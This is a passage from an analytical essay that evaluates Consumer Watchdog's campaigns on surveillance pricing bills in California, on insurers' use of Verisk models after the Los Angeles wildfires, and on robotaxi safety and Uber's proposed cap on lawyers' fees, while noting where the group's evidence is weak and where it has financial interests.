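The Uber and Lyft fares came from a Consumer Watchdog test with one pair of rides on each service. In his report, Kloczko shows the Lyft fares beside the two phones' battery levels and notes that an Uber data scientist said in 2016 that people with low batteries would accept higher fares. Uber said it did not use that information. Kloczko acknowledged that the cause of the fare difference was unclear. A single pair of rides can't show whether battery level affected the fare; he would have needed many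 pairs in which only the battery level differed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had the power to demand company records, began studying firms that sell pricing tools in July 2024. In January 2025, it reported in preliminary findings that at least 250 businesses had adopted technology capable of surveillance pricing. This figure gives little indication of how many charged individual prices. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025) calls the practice "difficult to measure," although the technology is widespread.

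Kloczko noted the study's limits in a post for Consumer Watchdog. He also reported that the FTC's new chair had closed public comments on it, and concluded that states would have to continue the work. By September 2025 he was saying that surveillance pricing "has become the norm," a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### AB 446

In his 2024 report, Kloczko argued that the CCPA, the state's main privacy law, had a loophole. It lets a business charge someone a different price if the difference is "reasonably related" to the value of that person's data. He proposed requiring stores to tell shoppers when they use personal data to set prices, and giving shoppers a right to the price they would have got without it. Companies that broke the law would pay a penalty.

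The bill that followed, AB 446 by Assemblymember Chris Ward, a San Diego Democrat, was stricter. It began as a ban on using personal data to set prices, and consumers could have sued to enforce it. Consumer Watchdog sponsored it with Consumer Reports and a grocery workers' union. The Assembly passed it 47 to 20 in May 2025, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 446* (2025).

Business groups warned that stores could face lawsuits over loyalty programs and other discounts. Ward added exemptions for loyalty members, students, teachers, veterans and older people. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee limited the bill to grocery stores, and Ward withdrew it. In Consumer Watchdog's *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, Kloczko blamed a "misunderstanding" that Senate leaders had apparently believed. He said opponents had kept running ads about lost discounts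 after Ward added the exemptions.

### AB 2564 and the argument over discounts

Ward tried again in February 2026 with AB 2564. Consumer Reports, the tech policy group TechEquity and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and Consumer Watchdog supported it. It would have stopped retailers from using personal data and software to set different prices for goods, and from varying online prices at random, as Instacart had done. An early version let public prosecutors seek $12,500 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill in May by 42 votes to 21, with 41 votes needed to pass.

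Senators then changed it heavily. By the final version of 21 August, a store could use personal data to offer discounts to:

- members who were leaving or whom it wanted back
- first-time visitors to its website
- people who had saved an item or left it in their cart
- people who had bought a related product
- loyalty members, people on a mailing list, and groups such as students and veterans

Most of these came with conditions. A discount for a past purchase, for example, had to be based on that purchase alone, without other personal data, and be the same for everyone who qualified. Senators also removed the bill's penalties. Prosecutors could probably still have enforced the bill through California's general law against unfair business practices. Kloczko did not mention the removal in his account of the bill's defeat, although a penalty had been one of his four proposals.

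The Senate passed AB 2564 by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August, the last day of the session, but the Assembly never held the vote needed to approve the Senate's changes. Two days later, in Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear*, Kloczko blamed "fear mongering" about small businesses. He argued that surveillance pricing suits large companies with a lot of data, and that under the bill a small shop could still have taken 20% off everything or rewarded its loyal customers. He called the idea that people would lose their discounts "simply inaccurate."

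He was right about the most common discounts. The bill's exemptions contradict state senator Chris Cabaldon's claim that it "erases the ability of small and medium-sized retailers to offer discounts." In early August, CalChamber's *Setting the Record Straight on AB 2564* (2026) warned that a shop without a website would find it hard to publish the terms online. Under the final version, a shop could post the terms in its stores if it offered the discount only there.

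But some discounts would have disappeared. Chamber of Progress gave the example of a small pasta sauce company with money for only a few coupons. A grocer could have sent them to everyone who had recently bought pasta, but couldn't have limited them to those who also like trying new brands, because that combines two pieces of data. A pet store would also have had trouble offering $4 off to a regular customer who had stopped coming, unless the customer had been a member. Kloczko's post doesn't address these lost discounts.

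In Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*, Rachel Michelin of the California Retailers Association agreed that the state should stop companies from using personal data to charge people unfairly high prices, but her group wanted a simpler rule without the limits on discounts. CalChamber also wanted the bill to cover only price increases.

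That rule would be easy to get around. In the thermometer example, the store could set a list price of $30, then send the worried parent a $6 coupon and the other parent a $12 one. They would pay $24 and $18, as before, and the store could call both prices discounts. State senator Catherine Blakespear raised this problem during the debate. AB 2564 tried to deal with it by measuring discounts against a genuine, widely available price, and a law aimed only at increases would need a similar test.

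Kloczko's explanation for the defeat is plausible, since both bills drew the same complaint. It is hard to confirm because the Senate left Assembly members only hours to vote on the final version, and they never did. Other states have had the same argument. Maryland passed a ban in April 2026 that covers only grocery stores, and Colorado's governor vetoed a bill over its effect on discounts.

California's attorney general is already investigating surveillance pricing by retailers, grocers and hotels under existing law, according to Mondaq. AB 2564 died with the two-year session, so supporters need a new bill. The next session opens on 7 December 2026, and Michelin has said she hopes to start with the points both sides agree on.

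## Algorithms in insurance and driverless cars

Insurers charged people different prices based on personal details long before online retailers did, and California regulates insurers much more strictly than retailers. Under Harvey Rosenfield's Proposition 103, an insurer must justify its rates with evidence the public can inspect. Someone who challenges a proposed rate, called an "intervenor," can recover the cost from the insurer after contributing substantially to the case. Consumer Watchdog regularly intervenes.

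Kloczko applies the same principle to insurance software. If an insurer can't show how a program arrived at a number, outsiders can't check whether the resulting rate is fair. Rosenfield told him the main problem with insurers using models was that "they want to use them and keep them secret."

### How software sets coverage and payments

In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed more than 12,300 buildings in the Los Angeles area. Kloczko worked on a three-part investigation of how insurers treated survivors, completed in January 2026, and hosted a related podcast, Consumer Watchdog's *Smoke & Mirrors* (2025). Kloczko explained in *Dive into Consumer Watchdog’s Investigative Series* that the work drew on court records, contracts and interviews, and told the story "from the perspective of policyholders."

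The third part, *How Technology Shapes Property Insurance* (Consumer Watchdog, 2026), is about Verisk, a data company whose products insurers use at almost every stage of a policy.

| Verisk product | What insurers use it for | Main evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 360Value | Estimating the cost of rebuilding a home when someone buys a policy, which sets the coverage limit | Court and government records, a study of a Colorado fire, one homeowner |
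| Xactimate | Estimating the cost of rebuilding after a loss | Two homeowners |
| FireLine | Scoring a property's wildfire risk | One homeowner and a letter from the insurer AAA |
| Catastrophe model | Predicting disaster losses in order to set rates | A Consumer Watchdog actuary's review of one rate request |

The evidence on 360Value is the strongest. The program takes a home's details from property records and replaces any missing ones with what it treats as comparable values. If the result is too low, the owner may not find out until the house burns down. Kloczko cited court filings showing that Farmers' agents had lowered the grades of homes in the program. *A broken system is keeping California homes underinsured*, a San Francisco Chronicle investigation he linked to, found that most major insurers rely on such tools despite knowing that they routinely underestimate costs. At least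 four of the state's largest insurers use a single program to set nearly all their customers' limits, according to the investigation's Online Journalism Awards entry.

Kloczko also cited a study of the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado that compared homeowners' coverage with the cost of rebuilding. About 76% had too little coverage, and 37% were severely underinsured. But Philip Mulder, one of the researchers, told Kloczko that the biggest factor was which insurer a person had chosen. If insurers use the same program but their customers' shortfalls differ widely, much of the problem must lie in how insurers and agents use it. Mulder suggested that agents have an incentive to enter quick, low estimates because a cheaper quote is easier to sell. Publishing Verisk's formulas would not remove that incentive.

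State Farm had insured Barbara Holub's Colorado home for about $850,000. After the fire, she and her husband paid $6,000 for someone to run Xactimate, which produced estimates of $2.1 million and $1.9 million. In Consumer Watchdog's *Smoke & Mirrors Episode 3* (2026), Kloczko concluded that this "seems like an insurance company problem."

Kloczko presents William May's case alongside Holub's, but May was not underinsured. His coverage limit was $3.4 million, and State Farm offered him $1.35 million for his Pacific Palisades home, about $1 million less than it would cost to rebuild. May complains that State Farm won't pay what the policy allows.

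Kloczko cited a law professor's analysis of 60,000 California claims, in which about two-thirds of the 9,000 people who lost their homes were underinsured. Klein, a professor at the same law school, has written that people still debate how many homeowners are underinsured and why.

The FireLine evidence comes from Mark Burton, whose AAA premium rose to almost $15,000. AAA blamed his FireLine score, which reflected vegetation, slope and road access. Burton said his house stood on flat ground and that he kept the trees trimmed. He had no way to check the score, which could still have been right because fire can spread from neighboring land. AAA said that it played no part in calculating the score and that using it was standard in the industry. Kloczko printed that explanation but no response from Verisk or State Farm.

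Kloczko went too far when he warned that Verisk's newer product, XactAI, would "take humans out of the loop" on claims. Verisk had described software that labels photos and sorts receipts, cutting the cost of those tasks from $12–$25 per claim to $3–$8. An adjuster could use it and still decide what to pay.

### Smoke damage claims

The first two parts of the investigation are mainly about people rather than software. Consumer Watchdog's *Lowball*, from July 2025, is a guide for owners whose homes survived the fires but filled with smoke and ash. State Farm paid one of them, Wendy Davis, $26,000 after an inspection that did not test for asbestos. Her own test found asbestos, and other companies quoted her $154,000 to clean the house and restore its contents.

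The guide also reports that in data from a residents' group, all 165 standing homes had elevated lead. People who suspect contamination are more likely to test for it, so the data can't show how common the problem was. A Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study gives better evidence of a wider pattern, finding that insurers had underpaid almost 40% of California wildfire claims in the previous decade.

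Consumer Watchdog's *The Subcontracting Underworld* contains the best document in the series, a deposition by Hamid Arabzadeh, a consultant who works mostly for insurers and their lawyers. He testified that he had inspected one home by looking, smelling and taking six tape samples. His report also listed sponge wipes, but he admitted he didn't believe he had used them: "It is just there." Years later, his firm suggested sea spray as a possible source of chemicals in a house about 25 miles from the ocean. This is good evidence of careless work by one consultant, but not of how all insurers' testers behave. Kloczko also stretched the testimony. Arabzadeh agreed that damage to a building was not a complex question if flames hadn't touched it, which *The Subcontracting Underworld* paraphrased as "smoke damage isn't real."

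Arabzadeh also sat on the state's 13-member task force on smoke damage. Consumer Watchdog feared that the task force's industry members would push for weak standards. The task force agreed that the state needed standards, according to the California Department of Insurance (2026), which then backed a bill to create them.

The department defended its wider response by pointing to the $22 billion insurers had paid, which it called the fastest and largest disaster relief in California's history. That total doesn't show whether each owner received the right amount. In June, *Like a Bad Neighbor* (DeLong, 2026) cited the department's own investigation of State Farm as evidence that the company had unfairly delayed, denied and underpaid claims.

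### Secret wildfire models

Kloczko's work on algorithms relates to Proposition 103 most directly through catastrophe models. Insurers in California used to base the disaster part of their rates on past losses. A catastrophe model instead simulates many possible fires, estimates the damage from each and calculates an average yearly loss. In 2024 the insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, approved rules that let insurers use these estimates to set rates.

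Mercury was the first insurer to request an increase in homeowners' rates under the new rules. It asked for 6.9%, or $85 million, just under the 7% at which consumers can demand a public hearing, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New Episode of Smoke & Mirrors Reveals How Tech and Algorithms Hurt*. Ben Armstrong, the group's actuary, told Kloczko that Mercury would not have qualified for any increase under the old method. He also said that three respected models can produce "wildly different results" from the same data.

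Armstrong's first point shows that the model raised the rate, but not that the rate is too high, because past losses can understate a growing risk. The second point is a better argument for openness. If the choice of model can change a premium that much, the public needs to know why an insurer's chosen model produces its result. Armstrong could not check this because the state's review keeps the models' inner workings confidential.

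The California Department of Insurance (2025) replied that the old system caused sudden increases after major fires and gave no credit for work that makes homes and communities safer. It added that insurers had raised rates for 30 years, often with Consumer Watchdog's agreement, without any duty to stay in the state. Consumer Watchdog answered that the new rules don't guarantee more coverage either. Rogers (2026), in *The AI Insurance Trap*, called the focus on algorithms a distraction from the damage done by Proposition 103. Rates that lag behind the risk can drive insurers away, but rates could rise with the risk even if the models weren't secret.

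Consumer Watchdog's alternative is a public wildfire model. In 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 429, a first step toward one. A public model would give homeowners a second estimate to compare with their insurer's, though it would not reveal how Verisk's model works. The rules could also change under Lara's successor, Jane Kim. Ding (2026) reports in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* that Kim has proposed state-run wildfire insurance.

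In June 2026, Kloczko warned on the Consumer Watchdog site that the same kind of modeling was "poised to come for California car insurance premiums." The group had raised a similar concern about Lara's draft rules in 2024. The modeling would probably affect drivers less than homeowners, because wildfire risk mainly matters for the part of a car policy that covers fire, flood and theft. Proposition 103 also requires insurers to base car premiums mainly on driving record, mileage and experience.

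### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission was deciding whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Kloczko urged it to refuse. He cited the city's count of more than 240 incidents that year, which Consumer Watchdog said the companies did not have to report. The commission approved the expansion, and he pointed out that a former Cruise lawyer had voted for it.

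A count of incidents can't show how safe the cars were without the number of miles they drove. But Kloczko's complaint about disclosure looked stronger after October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. The state Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Waymo's record has been much better. Its published comparisons, covering tens of millions of driverless miles, show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have.

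Kloczko supported two bills on driverless vehicles in 2024. AB 3061 addressed the gap he had identified the year before by requiring companies to report crashes, traffic violations and other incidents to the state. AB 2286 would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks. It was a blunter measure, because a truck that always needs an operator saves little labor, however safe it becomes. Newsom vetoed both bills that September.

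State policy on trucks has since moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026, the DMV allowed autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds on the roads with permits and added oversight and enforcement powers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### Uber, Nuro and legal liability

Uber plans to deploy at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years, using cars from Lucid and self-driving technology from Nuro. In February 2026, Kloczko used DMV records to argue that Nuro wasn't ready. Its cars drove fewer than 160,000 autonomous miles in California in 2025, compared with more than 3 million for Waymo. Nuro went less than 700 miles between human interventions, while Waymo went nearly 20,000, according to Consumer Watchdog. Nuro also drove fewer miles in 2025 than in 2024 and needed human help more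 often.

These figures imply roughly 230 interventions by Nuro's drivers, enough to suggest a real gap. Companies differ, though, in how cautiously their drivers take over, and a company testing new cars or harder routes may need more interventions. The figures are a good reason to ask Nuro questions, but they measure interventions rather than crashes, so they can't establish how often its cars would hit someone.

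Nuro says it has driven more than a million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. That record is reassuring about common crashes, though it excludes any for which Nuro was not at fault. It provides almost no evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a system several times more dangerous than a human would probably drive a million miles without one.

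Kloczko said that Uber could get away with using such unproven technology "only under the new limited liability rules that Uber proposes." Uber proposed a California ballot measure on car crash lawsuits. It would cap lawyers' contingency fees, which they collect only if they win, at about 25% and tighten the rules on recovering medical costs, according to Streetsblog California (2026). Consumer Watchdog's *A License To Kill*, published in March 2026, argued that Uber was weakening legal accountability just as it expanded its use of driverless cars.

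If a victim wins $300,000, a lawyer who takes a third receives $100,000, while one limited to 25% receives $75,000. The victim keeps $25,000 more, which is the best argument supporters have for the limit. But suing over a robotaxi may require software records and expensive experts, so some lawyers would turn down cases they now accept. If fewer victims can sue, Uber has less financial reason to prevent crashes.

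That is a reasonable concern, but Kloczko was wrong to say "only". By May 2026, months before voters could have approved the measure, Uber employees were testing the service and Nuro had a state permit to carry passengers with a safety driver. Gil (2026) reported in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that the companies began tests on public roads without safety drivers in November, with a commercial launch expected in early 2027.

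In a follow-up report, Consumer Watchdog (2026) called Uber's record with robotaxis "disastrous," citing a 2018 crash in Arizona in which one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. That car had a safety driver, and in 2020 Uber sold the unit that built it. The death raises fair questions about how Uber manages risk, but it is weak evidence about Nuro's technology.

### Fees and trial lawyers

Consumer Watchdog has a financial interest in some of these disputes. It has received "many millions of dollars" in intervenor fees, according to a column carried by InsuranceNewsNet. Insurers pass such costs on to their customers, as the California Department of Insurance noted in *Commissioner Lara defeats attempt to undermine California insurance market* (2026). The group also appears to have sought payment for two and a half years of work on the catastrophe model rules, according to a filing the department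 published.

Consumer Watchdog replies that its challenges are a bargain. In January 2026, it said it had saved policyholders $2.35 billion at a cost of 6 cents per $100 saved, or about $1.4 million. How much of that saving can be credited to the group depends on what the state would have approved without it. When Lara introduced a new way of reviewing rates in October, Balber (2026) argued in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* that the rules would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings.

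Consumer Watchdog opposes Uber's measure, as do trial lawyers, who would lose income under its fee cap. Supporters say the measure protects people from "predatory" lawyers, while Consumer Watchdog says it would take away injured people's right to full medical recovery. Kloczko also relies on lawyers who sue the companies he criticizes, including Thomas Loeser, who has sued Verisk, and Dylan Schaffer, who represents policyholders.

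These interests matter more for Armstrong's reading of the Mercury request and the homeowners' stories than for the DMV's mileage figures and Arabzadeh's sworn testimony, which anyone can check. Armstrong's employer earns fees by contesting such requests, and Consumer Watchdog chose which homeowners' stories to tell.
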